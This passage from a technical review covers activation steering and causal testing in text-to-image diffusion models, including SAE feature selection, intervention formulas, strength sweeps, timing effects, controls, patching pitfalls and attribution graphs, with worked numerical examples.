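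The team did include a control in a smaller experiment, which suppressed ten artistic styles with one feature each. They chose these features by comparing activations between styles, without the patch search. With the selected SANA-Sprint dictionary, a classifier failed to recognise the style in 53.8% of pictures when they suppressed the matching feature, and in 3.5% when they suppressed a feature for another style. This is good evidence that the effect was specific, although the matching feature's rate ranged from 100% for mosaics to 2.5% for neon lines. Another dictionary had a higher rate with the matching feature (89.0%), but also with a feature for another style (49.5%).

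Improving control of the target did not reliably reduce off-target changes. Contrastive queries raised the target score for all 15 dictionaries in all three models, but they reduced changes outside the outlined region for 14 dictionaries on Nitro, 8 on SANA-Sprint and none on SANA. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the search selects features by what activates them, while side effects depend on what their decoder directions add. Choosing the strength by target score alone makes this worse, since the strength with the highest score can change the background much more than one that scores almost as well. In one of their examples, doubling ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the dress without improving the match to "red dress".

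D-Scope is therefore a good way to get a shortlist. The positive scores suggest that features that detect an attribute often help produce it, but choosing among them still requires testing them. An attribution graph, which estimates how features affect later ones, could also help narrow the list.

### When no feature fits

A search like D-Scope's always returns the closest feature, even if the dictionary has none for the concept. Kulkarni and colleagues tested their SAE on several lists of concepts, counting a concept as covered if it was the best label for at least one of the SAE's 65,536 features. The SAE covered 96% of a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 73% and 55% of two longer lists based on ImageNet, the image collection they trained it on. Some of the uncovered concepts may still have a matching feature, since each feature gets only one label and that label may be a near-synonym.

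Their remedy, the concept-bottleneck SAE, keeps the roughly 30,000 features with the best combined scores for interpretability and steerability and deletes the rest. It then adds a new feature for each missing concept on the user's list and trains these features to match CLIP's prediction of whether the concept is in the picture. Average steerability rose by 27.5% in the main LLaVA model but by only 2.1% in UnCLIP. Part of these gains comes from deleting the lowest-scoring features, which raises the average without making any feature steer better.

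Steerability in one model also barely predicted steerability in the other. Across 1,329 concepts that the team had added for both LLaVA and UnCLIP, the correlation was 0.06. The two SAEs used different CLIP models and layers, so the features may differ as well as the networks that respond to them. Either way, a feature that works well in one system needs to be tested again in another.

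## Applying a direction: strength, timing and place

Once researchers have a direction, they still have to choose how to change the activations, by how much, and at which denoising steps and positions. The same vector can work or fail depending on these choices. In *SHIFT*, for example, a vector for removing Snoopy from FLUX.1-schnell's pictures worked when applied in the first two of four denoising steps but did almost nothing in the last two.

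### Ways to change an activation

In these formulas, v has length 1, s_i is the activation of SAE feature i and d_i is its decoder direction.

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | h′ = h + αv |
| Project a direction out | h′ = h − (h·v)v |
| Set feature i to the value β | h′ = h + (β − s_i)d_i |
| Rotate towards v | h′ = ‖h‖·(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖ |
| Map to another distribution | h′ = (1 − λ)h + λT(h) |

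Adding a fixed vector changes every position equally, while projection removes only as much of v as each position contains. Setting a feature to β changes each position by the difference between β and its current activation. With β = 5, a patch with activation 3 gains 2 units of d_i, and a patch with activation 7 loses 2. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) describes its edits as setting features to β in one part of the image and to zero elsewhere. But its formula subtracts only one unit of d_i elsewhere, so a patch that started at 3 would end at 2 instead of zero.

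Rotation preserves the activation's length. Suppose h = (12, 5), which has length 13, and v = (0, 1). Adding 11v gives (12, 16), which has length 20, and rescaling to length 13 gives (7.8, 10.4). The amount of the concept roughly doubles, but everything else shrinks by 35%. A large α therefore can't produce an oversized activation, but it can wipe out the rest of the content. *Angular Steering* (2025), a method for language models, rotates activations within a fixed plane instead. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) notes that a fixed rotation leaves different amounts of the concept in different tokens, because they start at different angles. One variant it tests calculates a separate rotation for each token so that every token ends up with the same amount.

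The last row of the table needs a map T. A mean difference matches only the averages of two sets of activations. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, also match their spread. They treat each number in the activation vector separately, sort its values from prompts without the concept (a) and with it (b), pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fit a straight line:

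T(a) = m_b + ω(a − m_a), where ω = Σ(a − m_a)(b − m_b) / Σ(a − m_a)²

Here m_a and m_b are the averages. (The paper prints the squared deviations of b in the denominator, but least squares gives those of a.) Suppose the values are 0, 2 and 4 without the concept and 5, 6 and 7 with it. Then ω = 0.5, and T maps 0, 2 and 4 to 5, 6 and 7. A mean shift adds 4 to each value and gives 4, 6 and 8, so the first and last fall outside the target range.

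The strength λ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full map). On a four-step version of SDXL, the full map raised the share of pictures CLIP classified as having the requested style from about 12% to 95%, and the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. The effect peaked at λ = 1 on both SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell. A method that adds a classifier's weights needed a strength of 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) used feedback control to produce stronger styles than a mean shift at medium strengths.

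Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, replace the straight line with a small neural network and add a gate C:

h′ = h + α·C(h̄)·(T(h̄) − h̄)

where h̄ is the average activation over all tokens. The gate is 1 if h̄ resembles activations from unsafe prompts and 0 otherwise. The team trained the network on pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, with a penalty for changing activations that were already safe. They tested it on Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and Infinity, an autoregressive model. The CLIP scores below measure how well pictures match harmless prompts.

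| | Z-Image: unsafe | Z-Image: CLIP | Infinity: unsafe | Infinity: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Fixed vector | 9.6% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Straight-line map | 2.6% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| Neural network | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

The straight-line map looks safest because, without a gate, it reduced Infinity's unsafe pictures to zero, but it did so by turning the pictures essentially into noise, and the CLIP score fell to 0.07. The neural network clearly beat the fixed vector on Infinity. On Z-Image, the difference is only about six pictures, because the team held out just a tenth of its 2,300 prompt pairs for testing. The team's new gates don't explain the gains, because the network's results in the table used no gate on Z-Image and an older, box-shaped gate on Infinity.

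The best place to steer also differed between the models. On Z-Image, steering only the text component left 2.2% of pictures unsafe, with a CLIP score of 0.32, while steering only the image component didn't help. On Infinity, steering worked well only when applied to both components.

### Choosing the strength

The effect of a given α depends on the length of the activations. Adding 10 units changes a vector of length 20 drastically but hardly affects one of length 2,000. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that in language models activation lengths vary considerably with depth and between model families, so it multiplies α by the length of each activation. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) also scales the push to the current activation. Xu and colleagues instead scale it by R, the typical activation length in unsteered pictures,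 so every patch they steer gets the same push.

Scaling makes strengths easier to compare but doesn't determine which one to use. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) found that language models often needed a steering vector at least as long as the activation. In Xu and colleagues' red dress example, 15% of the typical length was enough.

The usual solution is to try a range of strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), which analyses language models, recommends first finding the strength at which the output breaks down, then choosing the lower strength that produces the most of the concept within a fixed limit on quality loss. For images, the limit can be on off-target change. The invented example below, for a "smile" direction, measures this change with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by their features in a vision network and is 0 for identical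 pictures.

| Strength (share of typical length) | Faces smiling | Change outside the face (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 65% | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 88% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.45 |

Raising the strength from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 20 percentage points of smiles and 0.05 of off-target change. The next step adds only 3 points of smiles and 0.12 of off-target change, so 0.3 is a sensible choice. At 0.5, smiles become less common because some faces have broken down. The chosen strength should then be tested on new pictures, since the best result in a sweep is partly luck.

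*SHIFT* reports that raising the strength setting from 15 to 20 lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy by 2.8 and the score for legislators, which were meant to be preserved, by 0.2. Going from 20 to 25 lowered the scores by a further 2.0 and 0.9, so 20 is a natural place to stop.

But the trade-off between removal and damage doesn't always get steadily worse as strength increases. The same team tried removing glasses, hats and smiles, which appeared in 85% of unsteered pictures on average. Strengths of 10, 20 and 30 reduced this to 80%, 72% and 49%, while LPIPS outside the target rose to 0.27, 0.42 and 0.54. The step from 20 to 30 removed about three times as many targets as the step from 10 to 20 and added less damage, so it's worth testing the whole range of strengths before choosing one.

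Steering strength needs a new sweep after any change in guidance, because guidance can multiply the effect of steering. Guidance combines a run with the prompt and a run without it, and methods differ in which run they steer. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) adds its vector only in the run with the prompt. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) uses separate vectors for the two runs and for different groups of denoising steps.

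### Layout first, then style

To study timing in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs on activations from the start, middle and end of a 50-step generation. They could roughly predict where objects would appear using only the features active in the first step, when the model's estimate of the finished picture still showed nothing recognisable. On average, the predicted and actual regions shared 26% of their combined area.

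That result is a correlation, so the team also intervened at the U-Net's bottleneck. In one experiment, they tried to confine each of ten objects, such as a dog or a book, to a chosen quarter of the picture. In another, they added features across the whole picture for a cartoon look, a beach and a painting. They counted these edits as successful if the picture's CLIP similarity to the concept rose at all.

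| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful global edits | Average CLIP gain | Overall change (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Late edits had no useful effect on layout, since random placement would put the object in the correct quarter 25% of the time. A meaningless global edit might raise CLIP similarity about half the time, so the early and late success rates are less impressive than they look. Early global edits rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style.

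The stages differed in more than timing. For object placement, the strength setting was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage. A stronger edit in the middle stage might have moved more objects, but edits at 400 already distorted the pictures. One of them turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the existing book. The global edits also used different features at each stage. The team matched these features by comparing their word labels, and the early "cartoon" feature may have been a poor match.

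### SHIFT: one vector for all steps

*SHIFT* tests timing more cleanly because it applies the same vectors at different steps. It steers FLUX.1's text tokens after each of the 19 double-stream blocks. The vectors are mean differences over 20 prompt pairs for an object and 135 for nudity. To remove a concept, it subtracts from each token the vector for that position and restores the token's original length, so the edit is a rotation. It also steers the single vector that summarises the prompt.

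The team steers the output of the whole block because a concept changes both the tokens that enter a block and the update the block adds to them. Steering only the update would leave the change in the incoming tokens. But this argument considers a single block, and when 19 blocks are steered, most receive tokens that the method has already changed. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which steering the attention outputs instead removed Snoopy about as well but changed pictures of Pikachu much more. The FID (a measure of how much two sets of pictures differ) for Pikachu was 74, compared with 40 for steering block outputs. Early blocks also mattered more than late ones. Steering only the first seven lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.0 to 21.7, while steering only the last seven lowered it to 26.2.

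The strength depends on the prompt and on what the tokens contain:

α = γ·c·p / (1 − p)

Here γ is the base strength and c is the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the prompt and the concept's name, clipped to the range 0 to 0.15. A linear classifier estimates p, the probability that the concept is present in the block's text tokens, and the method caps p/(1 − p) at 20. With γ = 225, c = 0.1 and p = 0.5, α is 22.5. If the prompt is unrelated to the concept, c is near zero and the method hardly steers the tokens.

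On the 4,703 prompts that *CASteer* also used, a detector found 612 exposed body parts in FLUX.1-schnell's pictures without steering and 105 with it. The best method that changes the model's weights left 342. Steering at a constant base strength, without the prompt gate c, left 85 but reduced image quality slightly more. Removing a single concept therefore doesn't require the gate, but the gate limits the damage to other pictures. It also does more than match keywords, since only 1.5% of the prompts mentioned nudity explicitly. Steering also worked when the prompt called Snoopy "Charlie Brown's dog". The team didn't test prompts that an attacker had optimised to get around the method.

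The next table shows how timing affected Snoopy removal on four-step FLUX.1-schnell.

| Steps with steering | CLIP score for Snoopy |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0 |
| First two | 18.8 |
| Last two | 26.5 |
| All four, using the first step's vectors | 18.7 |
| All four, using separate vectors for each step | 18.7 |

Steering only the prompt's summary vector also gives 26.5, so steering the text tokens in the last two steps added nothing.

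The same vector works for every step, although its effect depends heavily on timing. A direction describes how the model represents a concept, and its effect depends on what the model does with that representation afterwards. By the later steps, the noisy image already contains the main shapes, and the text tokens have much less influence on the result.

This also makes the match between shared and separate vectors weaker evidence of a stable direction than it appears, because the vectors for the last two steps could be completely wrong without affecting the picture. When the team compared the directions themselves, the second step's was fairly similar to the first's. Later ones were less similar, but still more so than random directions would be. The experiment therefore shows that the first step's vector also works in the second step, which is all that matters for this model.

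The vectors computed on the distilled model also worked on FLUX.1-dev, where they reduced detections from 605 to 156. Vectors computed on FLUX.1-dev itself reduced them to 152. The two models' nudity directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.25 for a different concept. Distillation thus seems to have preserved much of the nudity direction, as it did in SDXL.

### Signs of failure

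No single measure catches every way that steering can fail.

| What goes wrong | Measure that catches it |
|---|---|
| Oversaturated colours | Average colour saturation, or FID against ordinary pictures |
| Lost layout | LPIPS outside the target, compared with the unsteered picture |
| Changed identity | Similarity to the unsteered face according to a face-recognition model |
| Picture no longer matches the prompt | CLIP score for the prompt |
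| No effect until sudden collapse | Directional CLIP at each strength in a sweep |

FID compares whole sets of pictures, so it can miss damage to a few of them. It can also improve while the pictures match their prompts less closely. *SHIFT* reports that removing seven kinds of inappropriate content from FLUX.1-dev at once improved FID on ordinary captions from 35.8 to 33.8 but lowered the CLIP score from 30.9 to 28.6. The CLIP score can miss a change of identity, because a portrait of a different woman can still match "a smiling woman" perfectly. *SHIFT* also found that without an upper limit on c, removing nudity could make the whole person disappear, which a nudity detector would count as a success.

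Directional CLIP checks whether the change in the picture's CLIP vector points the same way as the change from the original text to the target text. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) used this measure to study sudden jumps in FLUX.1. They generated pictures at five levels of each concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. As they increased α along a fixed direction, hair stayed straight and then abruptly became curly. The activations for the middle levels didn't lie on the line between the two ends, so steering in a straight line couldn't pass through them.

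Their remedy is to learn a curve g through the activations for all five levels, along with a function e that estimates where on the curve an activation lies:

h′ = h + g(e(h) + α) − g(e(h))

If g is a straight line, this is the same as adding a fixed vector. On one-step FLUX.1-schnell, the curve raised directional CLIP from 0.108 to 0.170 and lowered FID from 47.9 to 28.6. It still left 47% of the variation in the activation changes unexplained, compared with 62% for the straight line.

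Curvature may not be the only reason for the improvement. The team describes the path for age as nearly straight, yet using the curve reduced LPIPS from 0.49 to 0.14 at the middle age on FLUX.1-dev. The method can vary the length of the push as well as its direction, which could prevent a sudden jump even on a nearly straight path.

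## Testing whether a direction causes the change

Researchers test why a direction changes pictures by intervening on the network in several ways and comparing the results. The early template for these tests in image generators comes from work on GANs, which generate an image in a single pass and were popular before diffusion models.

### Switching units off and on

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied GANs that generate churches, bedrooms, conference rooms and other scenes. They worked with units. A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer and has a value at each position on a coarse grid. The team first used a segmentation model to find units that were active wherever the finished picture had, say, trees. Because such a match is only a correlation, they then forced sets of units to zero, or to the average value those units have where trees appear, and compared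 the two:

average causal effect = (tree pixels with the units on) − (tree pixels with the units off)

Switching off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, depending on which 20 the team chose. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, perhaps because the GAN had learned that bedrooms always have them. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a church generator. Tree pixels fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

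In the 2018 study, the team also switched off 20 units that were most active in pictures with visible flaws and, as a negative control, 20 random units. FID against real pictures fell from 43.16 to 27.14 without the flawed units and was 43.17 without the random ones. People found the altered picture more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons for the flawed units and 49.9% for the random units. The improvement therefore depended on which units the team switched off. An average picture would probably improve less, because the test used pictures in which the flawed units were highly active.

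Switching units on had less predictable effects. The same 20 "door" units, set to the same values, added a door of suitable size and style to a building but added nothing to the sky or a tree. The later layers suppressed the change where a door would be out of place.

### Adding, removing and patching

Adding a direction to a generator tests whether that direction is enough to produce the concept. As the door example shows, the result can depend on the rest of the picture.

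Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it to produce the concept. In a kitchen generator, one window unit predicted large windows with 78.2% accuracy, but the generator often drew large windows without activating it, so the unit isn't always necessary. A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) also notes that backup components may become active only when the usual one fails.

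Patching tests whether a particular place carries the information. The researcher runs the generator on "a smiling woman" (run A), stores an activation, and inserts it at the same place in a run on "a woman" (run B) that starts from the same noise. If the woman in run B now smiles, that place carries information about smiling. Patching along a single direction v of length 1 changes only the amount of v:

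h_B′ = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v

With v = (0.6, 0.8), h_A = (6, 2) and h_B = (3, 1), the dot products with v are 5.2 and 2.6, so the patch adds (5.2 − 2.6)v = 2.6v to h_B. This amount comes from a real run, unlike the α in steering.

Small patches are more informative than large ones, because replacing every text and image token at one depth of an MM-DiT, at every denoising step, would roughly reproduce picture A whatever the concept.

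### A test of viewing direction in PixArt-α

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) reports an unusually well-controlled test in PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer. The pictures show a red and a blue sphere from different angles, with the camera adjusted so that the spheres' centres always fall on the same pixels. In block 6, Ding found a plane (two directions) in which the activations at the spheres follow the cosine and sine of the viewing angle.

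Ding then edited the activations at the spheres and measured how accurately linear probes could still read the angle from later blocks. The last column shows how much each edit changed the model's noise prediction.

| Edit at block 6 | Share of variation removed | Error at block 7 | Error at last block | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| Remove the viewing plane | 31% | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.75 |
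| Remove six other main directions | 34% | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.28 |
| Remove a random plane | 0.2% | 7.0° | 7.0° | 0.68 |
| Rotate the viewing plane by 180° | – | 95.2° | 28.8° | 2.61 |
| Same-sized shift in a random plane | – | 27.1° | 11.0° | 1.71 |

Removing a random plane is a weak control because it removes almost no variation. Removing six other directions is a much better control because it removes slightly more variation than removing the viewing plane does and disturbs the prediction almost four times as much. Yet it hardly affects the angle, so later blocks get much of their information about the angle from the viewing plane. They also recover some of this information, presumably from the floor and shadows, which the edit didn't change. The last row shows that even a random shift can cause considerable error, so only part of the 95.2° error is specific to the viewing plane.

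Ding also tried to turn the camera by holding the plane at a new angle throughout generation. The spheres' material, the shadows and the ground texture changed, but the view moved by at most 7° when Ding requested 90° or 180°. This test used only eight pictures, and editing more than the spheres might have worked better. Still, it shows that later layers can depend on a direction that doesn't control the corresponding property of the picture.

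### Controls and a worked example

Seven controls cover most of the simple alternative explanations for a steering result.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same seed with and without steering | The difference comes from the starting noise |
| Reversed direction | Pushing either way along the direction has the same effect |
| Random direction of equal length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
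| Direction for an unrelated concept | Any meaningful direction has the effect |
| Plain prompt change | Steering looks useful only because nobody tried asking |
| Blind labels | The raters see what they expect to see |
| Held-out prompts | The direction or strength fits only the prompts used to choose it |

Suppose we steer "a portrait of a woman" with a "smile" direction at α = 8, using 100 seeds. Raters see the pictures in random order, without knowing which ones we steered.

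| Run | Smiling | Seeds that gained a smile | Seeds that lost one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12 | – | – |
| Smile direction | 71 | 61 | 2 |
| Reversed smile direction | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Random direction | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Hat direction | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| "Smiling" added to the prompt | 95 | 84 | 1 |

Using the same seeds with and without steering lets us count how many images gain a smile and how many lose one. If steering had no effect on smiling, gains and losses would be equally likely. A split of 61 gains to 2 losses would then essentially never happen, while 5 or more gains among 8 changes would happen 36% of the time.

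Reversing the direction removes smiles, as expected, but only 12 faces were smiling to begin with. A reversed direction does not necessarily produce the opposite concept. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* describes the reverse of its "old" direction as "not old", which could include middle-aged faces.

A single random direction could give an unusual result, so we try 20 and get between 9 and 19 smiles. This control is fairly easy to pass, because activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions and a random one largely misses them. We can make it harder by drawing random directions that vary in the same way as the activations. The hat direction produces 18 smiles, perhaps because it makes the portraits look more posed. The effect specific to the smile direction may therefore be closer to 53 faces (71 − 18) than to 59 (71 − 12).

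We use the blind ratings because a colleague who knows which pictures we steered counts 79 smiles instead of 71. Since we chose α using this portrait prompt, results on new prompts are a better estimate of what the direction does in general. On new prompts, such as "a chef in a kitchen", smiles rise by 44 points, from 10% to 54%.

Adding "smiling" to the prompt works better than steering, so steering would need some other advantage, such as finer control, to be worth using. The prompt also lets us check whether the model uses the direction v in ordinary generation. Removing v from the "smiling" runs lowers the count from 95 to 60, while removing another direction with the same variation lowers it only to 92. Patching the amount of v from the "smiling" runs into the plain ones raises the count from 12 to 35. The prompt therefore seems to work partly through v. On average, the prompt moves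 activations 3 units along v, while our steering moves them 8, and much of the steering effect comes from this larger shift.

Held-out examples should differ substantially from those used to find the direction. Ding compared PixArt-α's activations with a small network given only measurements of the spheres and their shadows. At new camera positions close to the training ones, both gave accurate angles, with errors of 4.5° for the activations and 2.4° for the network. At more distant positions, the errors were 6.5° and 63.4°. Results can also depend on the seed. *SharedSAE* (2026), which ranks features for removing objects, found its rankings stable across prompts but more sensitive to the seed than those of a single-step method, so it averages over several seeds.

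### Activations outside the normal range

Even a direction that passes all these controls may work only because the push takes activations to values they never reach in ordinary generation.

Patching reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a mixture of two natural activations can be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case. Suppose natural activations of some kind all lie within 5 units of a centre, and two of them are at (4, 1) and (1, 4) relative to it. Patching the first number of (4, 1) into (1, 4) gives (4, 4), which is 5.7 units from the centre. The paper also found unnatural activations after interventions with mean differences and SAEs.

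One reply is that many such departures are harmless because later layers ignore them. The trouble comes when they trigger computations that ordinary inputs never trigger. *reward-lens* (2026), a tool for models that score text, tries to separate the two cases. It measures how far a patched activation a is from the average μ of natural ones, taking into account how much activations normally vary in each direction:

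D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of natural activations. By default, it flags activations with D above 2, and treats them as harmful if the patch also has a sizeable effect. This threshold wouldn't suit FLUX.1. With 3,072 dimensions, even a typical natural activation has a D of about √3072 ≈ 55, so the threshold should come from natural activations that weren't used to estimate μ and Σ. The rule also can't tell a spurious effect from a real one that someone pushed too far. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests detectors of this kind on interventions where the correct answer is known.

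Another reply is to steer within the normal range. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along the curved surface on which natural activations lie, much like Butt and colleagues' curve in FLUX.1. A simpler option is to report the effect at the strength that an ordinary prompt produces, which is 3 in the smile example.

### Dormant pathways

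Makelov and colleagues raised a subtler objection. A patch can produce the right output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) present it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·(first unit) + 2·(second unit) + 1·(third unit)

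The output depends on the third unit. The first unit varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we patch a run with x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, using activations from a run with x = 5. The hidden units differ by (4, 0, 4) between the two runs, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. This happens because the direction combines the first unit, which varies with x, with the second, which can change the output.

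To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that can't affect the output and check whether the patch still works. Wu and colleagues reply that the correct direction, (0, 0, 1), fails this test, because the output falls from 5 to 1.8. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the test actually favours the wrong one. (Rescaling what remains to length 1 doesn't help, since both directions then give 5.)

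Wu and colleagues also doubt that the problem is common in practice. In GPT-2's feed-forward layers, Makelov and colleagues' patches produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, on a task that the model normally gets right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on the shift in the model's preference between two names, which can be large even if the answer stays the same.

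Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and prefer to call these effects facts about how networks represent information. Their criticism of the test is convincing, but the toy network still shows that a patch can succeed without identifying what the model uses.

This is another reason to prefer mean differences to trained directions as evidence about image generators. In the toy network, the mean difference would be (4, 0, 4), which leaves out the dormant second unit because that unit never varies. Makelov and colleagues also argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem than the hidden units of feed-forward layers, whose output matrix maps many directions to zero.

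### Different directions with the same effect

Several directions can have the same effect. If a small change v₀ has no effect on later layers, v and v + v₀ steer the model in the same way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) tested this in two language models by adding random vectors at right angles to steering vectors for traits such as politeness. The average difference in the measured trait was only 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. For sentiment in one model, a mean difference and a principal component had similar effects even though they pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54).

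The mathematical argument is stronger than these experiments. Random vectors usually have little effect, which makes them good controls. The tests also compare one steered run with another, so two vectors with almost no effect would pass as equivalent.

Image generators provide similar evidence. Ekin and Gandelsman compared their text directions for "smile" and "anime" with those from *SAEdit* and found cosine similarities close to zero, although both methods can make the edits. It is therefore safer to say "a smile direction" than "the smile direction". The removal and patching tests from the smile example could show which direction the model uses more.

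### Judges that share the method's bias

The model that scores the pictures may also have helped choose the direction, as SigLIP 2 did in Xu and colleagues' patch search. *GAN Dissection* has a milder version of this problem, because the same segmentation model matched units to objects and counted the objects that remained. That model also mislabeled distorted pictures. In an older bedroom generator, it matched units to "sky" and "building" until the team excluded units associated with unrealistic pictures. Steering that damages a picture could cause similar errors in automatic scoring.

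A direction's effect should be scored with a method that wasn't used to choose the direction. In the experiment on flawed units, both FID and human ratings improved. Surkov and colleagues select features for their editing benchmark by comparing activations, then score the results with CLIP and LPIPS. Blind human ratings are a better check than switching from one image-text model to another, since both models may have learned similar associations from similar data.

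### Do SAE features beat simple baselines?

Few studies of image generators compare SAE features with demanding baselines. In the steering benchmark of Xu and colleagues, the dense direction improved the target more than single features did. On SANA-Sprint, it also changed the rest of the picture less, with an LPIPS of 0.147 compared with 0.166 for the best dictionary's features. The result was similar on SANA. On Nitro, however, the features caused slightly less off-target change (about 0.055 compared with 0.060).

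The benchmark had no random directions, and tests in language models suggest that this omission matters. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs whose decoder directions stayed fixed at random values, and others whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on a test of editing specific facts (0.73 compared with 0.72). The rest of each SAE could still learn, and each dictionary had 32 directions for every dimension, so these baselines are stronger than a single random direction. Even so, the results show that good scores don't prove that an SAE has found the model's own features.

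*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) changed the language model instead of the SAE, comparing SAEs trained on a real model with SAEs trained on one with random weights. Several common scores didn't always distinguish the two.

There seem to be no equivalent tests for image generators. An untrained generator produces no recognisable pictures, so it could serve as a baseline for describing features but not for steering. A dictionary with random, frozen decoder directions would work for both. Researchers could train the rest of it on the same activations as the ordinary dictionary, then use the same feature search and range of strengths. If its features turned dresses red almost as often as the ordinary dictionary's, the search and the choice of strength would explain most of the effect.

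## Tracing how features act on one another

Even when a direction passes every control, we know only that pushing along it changes the picture, not how the model arrives at the concept. For example, FLUX.1-schnell often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. Its image tokens have a feature that is active on red areas, but suppressing that feature turns the sign white in only a minority of pictures. To find out why, we need to know which earlier features activated the red feature.

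Mazur and colleagues trace these connections with a method called DifFRACT. For one prompt and one denoising step, it produces an attribution graph, which maps how much earlier features contribute to a chosen feature. The approach comes from *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 study of language models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to models that take images as input.

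### Replacing the feed-forward layers

SAEs are awkward for tracing how features act on one another because each SAE describes activations at a single point. A feed-forward layer usually sits between two such points, and its thousands of neurons each apply a nonlinear function, so the effect of one SAE feature on a later one has no simple formula. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the layer's output from its input. Otherwise it works like an SAE, with feature activations z_i and decoder directions d_i. Before encoding, it scales and shifts the input by amounts that depend on the denoising step, much as *TIDE* does.

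The team trained 32 transcoders, one for the text tokens and one for the image tokens in each of the first 16 double-stream blocks. Each transcoder has 49,152 features. Without conditioning on the denoising step, the error for text tokens in block 6 roughly doubled, and the text transcoder in block 12 needed about four times as many active features to reach a similar error. The conditioning made almost no difference for image tokens in the two blocks where the team tested it.

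Transcoders were at least as accurate as SAEs with the same number of active features, so making connections traceable doesn't reduce accuracy. But the errors add up. When the team replaced all 32 feed-forward layers at once, the finished latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. The pictures kept their composition but differed in fine details.

### Making the contributions add up

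To build a graph, DifFRACT runs the original model once and stores its intermediate values. It then freezes the attention weights and the number by which each normalisation layer divides. It also adds each transcoder's error back as a constant. On this one input, the altered model gives the same output as the original, apart from rounding. As long as the same features stay active, each feature now affects later ones only through sums and fixed multiplications. The target feature's value before the ReLU, h, is therefore an exact sum:

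h = A₁ + A₂ + … + constant, where A_i = z_i·(g·d_i)

The vector g measures how much h changes when the residual stream changes at the point where source i adds its output. A single backward pass through the network gives g for every source, including the transcoder errors, the text vectors and the noisy latent. The full formula also includes a fixed gate that rescales each feed-forward layer's output.

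In this invented example, the target is the red feature, the prompt asks for a white stop sign, and g = (0.5, 1.5) for all three sources.

| Source | Activation z | Vector d | g·d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop sign" | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.5 | +6 |
| "Traffic light" | 2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | +1 |
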